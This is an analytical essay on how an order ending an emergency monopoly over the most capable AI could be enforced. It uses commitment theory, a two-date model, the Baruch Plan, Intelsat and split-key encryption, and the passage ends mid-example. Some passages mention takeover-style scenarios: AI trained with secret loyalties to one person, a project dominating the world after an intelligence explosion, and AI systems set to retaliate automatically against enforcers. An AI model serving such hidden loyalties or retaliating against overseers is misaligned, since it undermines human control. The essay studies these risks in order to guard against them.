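# Enforcing an order to end emergency control of the most capable AI

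## A temporary AI monopoly and the order to end it

An emergency AI monopoly gives one state, company or coalition of states the sole right to develop the most capable AI for a limited time, to deal with an acute danger. The grant of that right is the emergency mandate, and its recipient is the holder. The holder promises to give up control once the danger has passed. At some point a court, legislature or international organisation (the ruling body) declares the mandate over and orders the holder to stop. By then the holder has the best AI in the world and the ruling body may have nothing comparable, so it is unclear what could make the holder obey.

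No temporary AI monopoly exists as of December 2026. Several companies compete to build the most capable AI, and no government has given any of them, or itself, the sole right to it. No holder has yet obeyed or defied an order to end such a monopoly, so the evidence comes from theory, from AI cases that resemble part of the problem, and from the conduct of other holders of exceptional power.

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Because the weights are a computer file, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further, and a holder that hands over one copy may have kept another.

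Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Chips are harder to hide than files, and most of them are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China.

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, for instance by writing and running programs. Compute limits how many agents can work at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, put the upper bound for the near future at nearly two billion, if they run on cheap models. A holder with that many agents needs far fewer human staff, so fewer people can refuse its orders.

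### The case for a single project, and for ending it

The usual case for a temporary monopoly starts from the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful mental work. Several projects are trying to build it first, and one that stops to test its system falls behind. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that merging the Western projects would reduce racing between Western companies. If pooling their chips also lengthened the lead over China, the merged project could pause when a pause is most valuable, between human-level AI and AI far above it (superintelligence). Security might improve too, since there would be fewer systems to guard and a government would probably help protect them. In Forethought's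 *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that pooling resources in a project of several countries could mean a larger lead and "more breathing room to pause".

Recent forecasts make this more urgent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. They propose an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but a government that believed the forecast and could not get the agreement might well seek sole control instead.

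None of the benefits is certain. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Western one. A government that has sold the merger to its public as a way to beat China may find a pause politically harder. A single project is also a more attractive target for thieves, and if it grows large enough, its additional staff and buildings give them more ways in. Forethought's best guess, loosely held, was that centralisation would probably do net harm, mainly because it concentrates power. Competition restrains a company whether or not anyone enforces it, whereas the checks inside a single project are policies that the project can reverse. Forethought asked what, concretely, would stop the project from reversing them once it had huge amounts of power, and had seen no plan that looked nearly robust enough.

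This is why some people want the monopoly to have an end date. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, tentatively favours an explicitly interim arrangement, for example one with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. Its main reason is that nobody knows how to govern a world with superintelligence, and that people will do a better job after more thought and with AI's help. The precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States quickly got interim terms in its own favour in exchange for a commitment to negotiate definitive ones later.

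Restricting AI development also means forgoing some of its benefits. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals for broad limits foresee an end to them for this reason, but that few authors have worked on how the limits would end. Finke has in mind treaties that cap training compute for every signatory. A monopoly is a harder case because one party gains from each extra month.

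### Three kinds of holder

Enforcement looks quite different depending on who has the mandate.

MacAskill and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, consider a private company the least likely holder of an AI monopoly to end up governing the world, because its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. States do use such authority. In June 2026 the US government issued an order against the models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Controls inside the company are weaker, since corporate boards were not designed to restrain political power. A chief executive whose AI obeys him could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

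When a state holds the monopoly, its courts and legislature have formal authority over the project, but they depend on the executive that runs it to enforce their orders. Only other states could compel the state as a whole. They could demand access to the weights and back the demand by threatening war or withholding components that chip factories need. An international organisation that rules against a great power has to rely on its members to take these measures.

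Members of a coalition can restrain each other, but outsiders have less leverage over a coalition than over a single state. If one member government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it, provided they have real control over the project (one draft treaty includes voting rules and kill switches for this). Outsiders, however, face more hard power than any single state has. The coalition may also contain the whole chip supply chain, in which case outsiders can't use a chip embargo to enforce the order. Breadth makes a coalition more legitimate than a lone state, but it also leaves hardly anyone able to pressure the members if they agree to keep the monopoly.

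A monopoly that starts with a company can also pass to a government before it ends. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that a government would hastily step in once a private project became very powerful. A ruling body that had prepared an order for a company would then have to enforce it against a state.

### "The project's choice"

They argue that the order may come too late. They assume that the builders of AGI can make it follow the aims they give it. Somebody has to decide whose aims those are, and the obvious default is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and any later change to the AI's written principles. The board would then control the AGI and the systems it helps to build.

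An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does much of the AI research and capabilities climb quickly to superintelligence. If one also occurs, the project gains a large enough lead to dominate everyone else, unless others check it in time. The speculative examples in Forethought's note include automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very rapidly, disarming other military powers without bloodshed, and stopping everyone else from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. At that point the project is a de facto world government. It might give power back by publishing the model or passing the weights to political leaders, but that "would be the project's choice".

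If this is right, the holder could ignore a ruling against it. But each step in the argument is conditional, and the outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without third parties. A holder that still needs foreign chip-making equipment in the second year of its mandate cannot ignore foreigners that year. The paper does not predict which case will hold, but it argues that the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

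### The dispute over decisive advantage

The end state is called decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. Both parts of the definition matter, since a three-year lead is a different problem from a permanent one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view of those who expect such an advantage. On this view, advanced AI would produce novel weapons, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and beyond some point the leader could keep its lead forever or widen it. The paper also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive, because in an intelligence explosion months could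 separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

Several analysts doubt it, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest explain that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. They cite a forthcoming analysis by Coates that concludes this is unlikely. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would have few easy victories, because militaries at war respond to each other. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems that excel in controlled settings often fail badly against an adversary, so no state can be confident that its investments will lead to superiority.

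*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) takes a middle position, that deterrence survives in some scenarios and fails in others. Its most useful observation is that if AI found a weakness in a system such as a submarine fleet within a year, the defender could not rebuild the fleet before the attacker exploited it. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, for example, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. On the economic side, the American research organisation RAND notes that both camps often argue from competing intuitions, with no shared framework for distinguishing a temporary first-mover gain from one that reinforces itself.

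The sceptics are probably right about conquest, at least while the technology they discuss is hypothetical. But the test for a mandate should be whether its holder could defy an order to end it, which takes much less power than conquest. Nuclear forces protect a country against attack on itself, and it is hard to imagine any government launching missiles to make a rival delete a file of weights. A great power can already ignore an international tribunal without superintelligence. If decisive advantage turns out to be impossible, the holder can still be pressured, but somebody has to apply enough pressure to make it comply.

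### How far ahead the leader is

How much pressure outsiders can apply depends heavily on how far ahead the leading developer is, and that lead is currently short. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored 174, as Bogaart and colleagues reported, against 169 for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. The lead may be shorter than that, because Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points and four months. At that rate, five points equal two and a half months.

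The gap closed even sooner than that. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks it behind only Fable 5.2 and scores it five points above its predecessor on the firm's own scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also puts both models at the top of Epoch's index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Anthropic and OpenAI sharing first place, with Google close behind. A fair estimate of the current lead is therefore a few weeks to four months, more likely near the low end.

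Recent leads in AI capability have been short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023 and that no later model had led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and summer 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

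If a government held the monopoly, the relevant lead would be its country's lead over other countries, which is longer than one company's lead over another. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. China does have many developers trying to catch up. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of them, against three American leaders. An American government that took over all three would start more than half a year ahead, while any one of the companies alone would be weeks ahead.

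The order is much harder to enforce when the holder has a long lead. A holder seven weeks ahead gives up little by obeying, since its rivals will soon have equally capable AI. Its customers and allies can go elsewhere in the meantime, and rival engineers understand its systems well enough to notice a false declaration. None of this is true of a holder two years ahead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve a particular person, could be very difficult to detect when a project has a significant technological advantage over its overseers. A hidden training run would presumably be at least as hard to find.

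Months are an unreliable measure of a lead, however, because the pace of AI progress changes. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. At double the pace, a four-month lead represents as much progress as an eight-month lead used to.

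The mandate would lengthen the lead further. Leads are short today because developers compete, and a monopoly would end that competition. Rivals would stop, and the holder would pool the chips. It would also have no commercial reason to release its best model, so outsiders couldn't measure the lead. If the mandate runs for two years and everyone else respects it, the holder finishes at least two years ahead. Theft could shorten that lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for the next generation of systems, and maybe the weights. Without a theft, outsiders would have the most leverage before they grant the mandate, and it would shrink until the day the ruling body ends it.

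## Why a promise to give up power may not be kept

The holder of emergency control promises to give it up while it still needs other people's consent, but has to keep the promise when it may no longer need them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best for its maker when announced is no longer best when it falls due. The problem arises whether or not the holder meant the promise when making it.

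*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account of why a promise may not be kept. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. People would stay away if they believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees there. But they expect the government to protect any houses that exist, so they build, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. The government makes a sensible choice at each step and ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

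Patents are closer to the AI case. An inventor does the work because she expects a patent, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everybody use it. Hardly anyone recommends this, because it would discourage the next inventor. Under an AI mandate, the other states are in the inventor's position. They halt their own projects first, and the holder is due to give up control only after it has benefited from their doing so.

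Kydland and Prescott prove the point for two periods. The government chooses a policy for each period, and the public acts in the first partly on what it expects in the second. They define a policy as consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that later policymakers will choose in the same way. The best plan allows for the effect of second-period policy on first-period behaviour. A government that chooses again in the second period ignores that effect, because the first period is over. The two choices coincide only if people's expectations did not influence what they did, or if what they did makes no difference to the result. Neither is true of an AI mandate, because the others stand down in the expectation that the holder will give up power, and the holder has its lead because they stood down.

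The proof assumes a government with goals that everyone shares, a correct understanding of the economy and full regard for the future. So a holder might break its word without being greedy or short-sighted. It could reach the end of its mandate, see two rivals preparing to restart their programmes, and honestly conclude that the world is safer if it keeps control.

A government also suffers when it cannot bind itself to its promises. In the paper's inflation example, the public expects the government to push up prices to reduce unemployment, so prices rise and unemployment stays the same. Likewise, a body seeking emergency control of the most capable AI might never be given it if people expect it to keep that power afterward, even in an emergency where everyone would benefit from granting it.

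### Promises when power is shifting

The government in these examples is no stronger in the second period than in the first, but a holder is much stronger by the end, which makes its promise harder to believe. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when war destroys part of what they fight over and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One common answer is that they misjudge each other's strength. Powell assumes that both sides know everything and finds that bargaining can still fail if power shifts quickly enough.

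In an illustrative example, two states dispute a territory, and war would destroy a fifth of its value. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.4 this year and 0.7 in any later year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the territory's value. If it waits, it will have to concede as much as the rising state could expect to get by fighting, which is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving it with 0.44. A declining state that cares about the long run therefore attacks now. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only to 0.6, waiting would leave the declining state with 0.52, and there would be no war. In general, patient states go to war if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. In this example, that means war occurs if the chance rises by more than 0.25.

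Both states would do better if the rising state could credibly promise to settle for less than 0.56. The other state has no reason to believe such a promise, because the rising state could get 0.56 by force next year.

Powell applies the same reasoning to disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where any concession strengthens the opponent and can lead to further demands. An AI mandate is such a concession. The other states shift power to the holder by standing down, and refusing the mandate is their equivalent of attacking early. Powell also compares agreements between states to arbitration. Two firms can save money by sending a dispute to an arbitrator, but only if the loser can't ignore the decision. The ruling body is in the arbitrator's position, and the holder may well be able to ignore it.

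Inside a country, the state often cannot enforce such bargains, for reasons the economist Daron Acemoglu explained in 2003. Private parties can rely on a contract because the state will enforce it, but no one can enforce a contract in which the people who control the state promise to limit their own future use of it. A bargain over political power therefore holds only as long as it suits whoever has the power. *The Political Coase Theorem*, named after the idea that bargaining should lead to efficient policies whoever holds power, reports a laboratory test. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more of these than others and even if using them meant redistributing power. Laboratory stakes are tiny, but the result agrees with the theory.

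### A model with two dates

A small model can combine these arguments. On the day of the grant, the others hand over the mandate and the holder promises to leave. On the day of the order, the ruling body tells it to go. Leaving is worth R to the holder, which includes whatever it keeps, such as money, safety from prosecution and a share in later benefits. Staying is worth H, but with probability p the others manage to punish the holder, at a cost to it of S. On average, then, staying is worth H − p × S, and the holder obeys if

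p × S ≥ H − R

In words, the expected punishment has to be at least as large as the gain from staying.

As an illustration, suppose that on the day of the grant H = 100, R = 60, S = 50 and p = 0.9. The expected punishment of 45 exceeds the gain of 40 from staying, so a holder that expected these conditions to last would intend to obey and could truthfully say so. During the mandate, its AI improves. The value of control rises to 140, and p falls to 0.6 because the holder can hide more and withstand more. The expected punishment is now 30 and the gain from staying is 80, so the holder defies the order it had intended to obey.

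Either change alone would have been enough to make the holder disobey. At H = 100, the holder stops obeying once p drops below 0.8. At H = 140, even certain punishment is too weak, since S is 50 and the holder gains 80 by disobeying. With H at 140 and p at 0.6, the others would have to raise either S from 50 to about 133 or R from 60 to 110 to restore obedience.

Different ways of enforcing the order change different terms. Split keys lower H because control is worth less to a holder that cannot use it alone. The prospect that staff or AI systems will refuse to work for a holder in breach also lowers H. A precise order and good inspection raise p. Courts and legislatures raise p where they can reach the holder's officials, and raise S where they can cut its budget. Chip suppliers and other states mainly raise S, as do assets the holder placed with a third party in advance. Immunity and a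 share of the benefits raise R.

The model treats p as fixed, which favors the enforcers, but p depends on whether they will carry out the punishment. Punishing the holder would hurt them too. By the day of the order, their hospitals and armies may depend on the holder's AI, and they may prefer a settlement, much as the government in the flood plain example prefers to build the dam. A holder that foresees this will estimate p to be far lower than the treaty suggests. The model also treats the holder as one person, but S may fall on a whole country while the few people who decide feel little of it.

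### What a costly signal can prove

When the grantors give the holder power, they want to know whether the holder will obey later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. Game theorists also require that keeping the promise will be the rational choice when the time comes, and the inequality above tests this condition.

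Patell and Guest examine a related promise, in which the United States tries to keep its adversaries from attacking first by assuring them that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. What they call the power shift problem is that a penalty for breaking the promise must still matter to the United States once it is more powerful. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks huge today may be trivial by then. The type shift problem is that a state's "type", meaning how much its decision-makers would want to exploit an advantage, can change. New people may take office, or the same people may find that dominance is within reach.

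They also calculate how much risk of a "type shift" a rival can tolerate, meaning the risk that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. Let q be the chance of this shift, c the rival's loss from a preventive war, and V the rival's loss if the dominant state exploits it. The rival holds back only if q ≤ c/V. If being exploited is ten times as bad as war, the rival prefers war when it sees more than a 10% chance of a shift, however sincere the promise.

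A state can back its promise by accepting costs, and Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds. *Tying hands* means accepting a penalty that applies only if the state breaks its word. The usual example is a public vow, which exposes the government to anger at home and abroad if it reneges. In their model this works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage, which is the two-date test with certain punishment. They doubt that ordinary embarrassment is enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains. Foreign governments usually punish each other over years of repeated dealings, and a dominant state could ignore that punishment.

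*Sunk costs* are costs that the state pays at once, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is partly a sunk cost, and in a crisis it can show that a government is serious about fighting. But sunk costs do not work for showing restraint. Suppose, again for illustration, that a preventive war would cost the state making the promise 30, and that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing extra to a restrained one. The restrained government will pay up to 30 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one will pay up to 130 because it also gets to dominate afterwards. An aggressive government will therefore copy any payment that a restrained one is willing to make, and the rival learns nothing from it. Similarly, a company that spends a fortune on safety research to win an AI mandate shows how much it wants the mandate, but not that it will leave.

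*Installment costs*, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, come later, but the state still pays them whether or not it keeps its promise, so they fail for the same reason. *Reducible costs* are more promising. The state pays up front and recovers the money if it behaves as promised. Bomb shelters do this for a threat to fight, because a government that builds them recovers part of the expense through lower losses if war comes. To back a promise of restraint, the state could place assets in escrow with a third party that returns them only if the state keeps its word. The deposit must exceed the gain from breaking the promise, and it may be politically impossible to raise a sum large enough to deter a country with powerful AI.

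The two shift problems and the result on sunk costs apply to an AI mandate with little change. Tying hands should work somewhat better, at least within a democracy, because voters may be less willing to forgive a leader who defies their own supreme court than one who breaks a promise to an adversary.

The biggest difference is in c. The grantors can protect themselves by refusing the mandate rather than starting a war, so c becomes the harm they expect from facing the danger without a holder. In a mild emergency that harm is small, and modest suspicion should be enough for them to refuse. In a severe emergency they may reasonably accept a high risk of never getting the power back. This gives anyone who wants the mandate a reason to exaggerate the danger.

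Better ways of making commitments could also help the holder resist giving up power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that people might use AI agents to carry out promises with complicated conditions, and warns that the same ability enables extortion and brinkmanship. For instance, the holder could instruct its systems to retaliate automatically against anyone who tries to enforce the order.

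### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its monopoly. It had only about half a dozen bombs that summer, according to Goldschmidt, a former director of the French Atomic Energy Commission. In March a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had proposed a United Nations authority that would control all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

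Bernard Baruch, a financier, turned this into the official American offer and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only once a system of control was working and penalties were in place that no country could veto. He said a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

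The Soviet Union could have said the same about the American promise. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and required nothing comparable from the United States at that point. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could take the information and then abandon the process while losing little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He argued that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium, and that the plan required them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

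Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, their owners would destroy them within three months, the veto would remain, and each country's laws would set the penalties. The Americans refused. Their army was demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, they would not give up the bomb without adequate international controls. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that neither side changed its position over the next six months. According to a Department of Energy history, American plants kept producing bomb material at full speed during the talks.

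In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

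Under the two-date model, the Soviets had good reason to expect American defiance. H was high because the bomb made up for a shrinking army and many American officials believed it gave them power in negotiations. R looked low to people who were confident of staying ahead in any arms race for years. And p × S was close to zero, because the only real sanction against a country that broke the agreement was war, and the United States had the only atomic bombs.

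The plan also faced obstacles other than the promise. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and that both governments valued the talks for propaganda. They think the plan would probably have failed even with better policymaking. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether the Soviets would have believed a monopolist that really meant to give up its monopoly. But the order of the steps would have been a problem even for sincere governments, since whichever moved first would have lost something it could not get back if the other stopped.

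A future holder would differ from the United States of 1946 in two ways. The United States already had its monopoly when it offered to give it up, whereas a holder would make its promise while the others could still refuse, so they could demand much more in return. Less encouragingly, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. H could therefore keep rising for as long as the mandate lasts.

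### When a holder might keep its word

A holder that expects to need other countries later has a reason to protect its reputation. In the model, a damaged reputation is part of S. Patell and Guest think a record of restraint makes new promises easier to believe, and that even a dominant state would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could outgrow everyone else in peace. They doubt concern for reputation is enough without other measures, for the reasons they give about public vows. Like other outside pressure, this concern weakens as the holder's lead grows.

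Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the effects of uncertainty. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the country would abuse it. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the reassurance has to last only until they catch up. Patell and Guest consider these conditions the realistic ones, and think moderate reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war.

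This argument is persuasive about what rivals will believe, but it has less bearing on what the holder will do. A rival can sensibly decide not to start a war over a 5% risk of domination, and the domination may still happen. Uncertainty could even harm those who grant a mandate, because it makes them willing to accept weaker assurances.

The holder is also uncertain about its own lead and about what the others could do to it, but with the illustrative numbers above, this uncertainty does little to restrain it. Defying the order leaves the holder 5 worse off than obeying if its position is the same as on the day of the grant, and 50 better off if its position has improved as described. A holder that goes by the average outcome will therefore defy the order if it thinks the chance that its position has improved is greater than one in eleven. Uncertainty would restrain it more if S were much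 larger, for example because failure meant war or prison.

Some holders will want to give up power, perhaps because the danger has passed, the programme is a burden, or a government would like to be remembered for giving the power back. For such a holder, R is larger than H, so no threat is needed. But the grantors cannot easily identify such a holder in advance, and a mandate of several years may outlast the people who made the promise. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but concede that a record from ordinary times may not predict how someone behaves with extraordinary power. Asking for a deposit is a better test, because a holder that means to leave expects to get all of it back and so has little reason to refuse even a large one. The grantors should be wary of any candidate that refuses.

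## Building the ending into the mandate before it is granted

Other states have the most bargaining power before they grant the mandate, so the original terms should include whatever will restrain the holder later. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue similarly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the legal and technical machinery for a worldwide halt to AI development would need to exist before anyone decides to use it. Possible restraints on a mandate range from an expiry date, which takes almost no effort to add, to chips that stop working unless authorized, which nobody makes yet.

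### Powers that lapse unless renewed

An expiry date is the simplest device. The mandate might run for a year and then end unless the grantors vote to extend it, so nobody has to assemble a majority to take power away from the holder.

Without such a date, the holder may have a legal veto over its own removal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty ends either as its own provisions specify or with the consent of all the parties, and the holder is a party. Finke also surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specifies criteria for ending the treaty as a whole, so the drafters of a mandate would have little to copy.

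The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a cleverer version, which Patell and Guest cite as a partial precedent for automatic punishment. If a participant reported a significant breach to the UN Security Council, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally use its veto to protect a friendly state from sanctions, but under this deal a veto could only block the resolution that would keep sanctions from returning. If an AI mandate needed a new Council resolution every year, the holder could keep the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish but couldn't use it to extend the mandate.

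A holder can still get around an expiry date by reinterpreting the mandate's words. The War Powers Resolution, an American law, requires the president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Patell and Guest recall that in 2011 the US government argued that the limit did not apply to its air strikes on Libya because they were not "hostilities". A mandate that expires "when the emergency is over" could be reinterpreted in the same way, much more easily than one that expires on a calendar date.

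Renewal can also become routine. Finke expects interested parties to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote, and thinks developers who are confident the limits will end would spend the remaining time preparing to restart. Under an AI mandate, the holder could point to those preparations as evidence that rivals are about to race, which would be its best argument for another year. A cap on the number of renewals would help a little, but a majority that wants one more year can usually vote to lift the cap.

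Even when an expiry date works, it ends only the holder's permission to control the AI and leaves the weights on the holder's computers. The other states regain the right to build their own AI, which gradually makes control less valuable to the holder, and everyone can see that the holder is in breach if it keeps control.

### Intelsat

The United States, the leading power in Intelsat, accepted a smaller role there, as it had agreed to do. The interim agreements of 1964 allotted votes by expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% because Americans made the most international telephone calls. Its share shrank as new members joined, but a cap on the newcomers' votes kept it from falling below 50.5%, so the United States could block any proposal.

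The allies had some influence too. According to Forethought, fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the satellites.

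In return for these terms, the United States had to convene negotiations on permanent ones, which it did in February 1969. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, once two thirds of the members had signed. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition period until 1979. The American majority therefore lasted nine years, and American management lasted up to fifteen.

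The United States went through with this partly because it had already got what it most wanted. It was losing the space race and needed a quick success, and it wanted a system that would reach developing countries before the Soviet Union could. That required control over the early technical choices, particularly whether to use satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator. By 1969 the network covered the globe.

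The United States also still needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. A system imposed by force of technology would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union. All the negotiators expected the American lead to shrink, so each further year of control was worth less than the last. In the two-date model, H was falling while R stayed high, since the United States kept a large vote in a working network.

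An AI holder may be in the opposite position, with a lead that grows during the mandate. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Satellites were also easier to share. Armed forces set up their own classified systems, so the United States could give up control of Intelsat without losing much military strength, but the same AI model may design both medicines and weapons. On the other hand, the United States did not need its allies' technology in 1964, whereas today it depends on TSMC in Taiwan for chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. That dependence would weaken if the United States built its own industry, or once it owned enough chips.

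The interim Intelsat agreements required the parties to renegotiate but did not lapse automatically. American negotiators had hoped to prolong the interim period as long as they could, and if the talks had collapsed, the agreements would presumably have stayed in force. An AI mandate modelled on Intelsat should therefore add an expiry date.

### Who votes on enforcement

MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project, which he based on Intelsat, requires members to agree on definitive terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Like Intelsat, it has no provision for what happens if they fail, so the member that gains most from the interim terms has a reason to stall.

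The voting rule is a bigger problem. The draft has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. As Forethought sets out the shares, the United States gets 52% and the other eight founders get 15% between them. A further 10% goes to countries in good standing, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. Everyone except the United States has 48% in total, so if the United States broke the agreement, it could block enforcement against itself.

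The voting balance could get worse because companies may buy shares but may not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only the other 77% would carry votes. The American 52% would then be 67.5% of the vote, enough for the United States to pass major decisions alone. A summary of the proposal would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, but the treaty text omits that condition. Including it would only make enforcement harder.

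With an expiry date, the same threshold would favor the other members. If a two-thirds vote is needed to *extend* the mandate, the United States has to find almost 15 points among the other members, and the mandate ends if they refuse. The condition about founders then becomes useful, because it stops the United States from extending the mandate by itself even if companies buy all the available shares.

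Another repair would be to suspend the vote of a member accused of a breach. If the United States were accused, the other members would need two thirds of the remaining 48 points, or 32, which they could reach without it. It is doubtful that the United States would sign such a clause. MacAskill gives it a majority because he thinks it would refuse to join on worse terms, though he expects many of his specifics to be wrong. But refusing the clause would be a warning sign, as refusing a deposit would be.

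### Split keys

Winning the vote only produces another order, which the holder can also ignore. MacAskill therefore proposes that the project encrypt the weights and divide the means of decrypting them among the nine founders, so that at least six must take part to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note, suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing.

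The method works with points on a line or curve, and small numbers are enough to show how. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The value at x = 1 is 10, so the first party receives 10. The value at x = 2 is 13, so the second receives 2. The value at x = 3 is 16, so the third receives 5. The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

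Two points determine a line, so any two parties can work backwards:

- The first and second parties subtract 10 from 2 and get −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. That is the slope, and 10 − 3 = 7.
- The second and third subtract 2 from 5 and also get 3. Two steps back from the second point, 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7.
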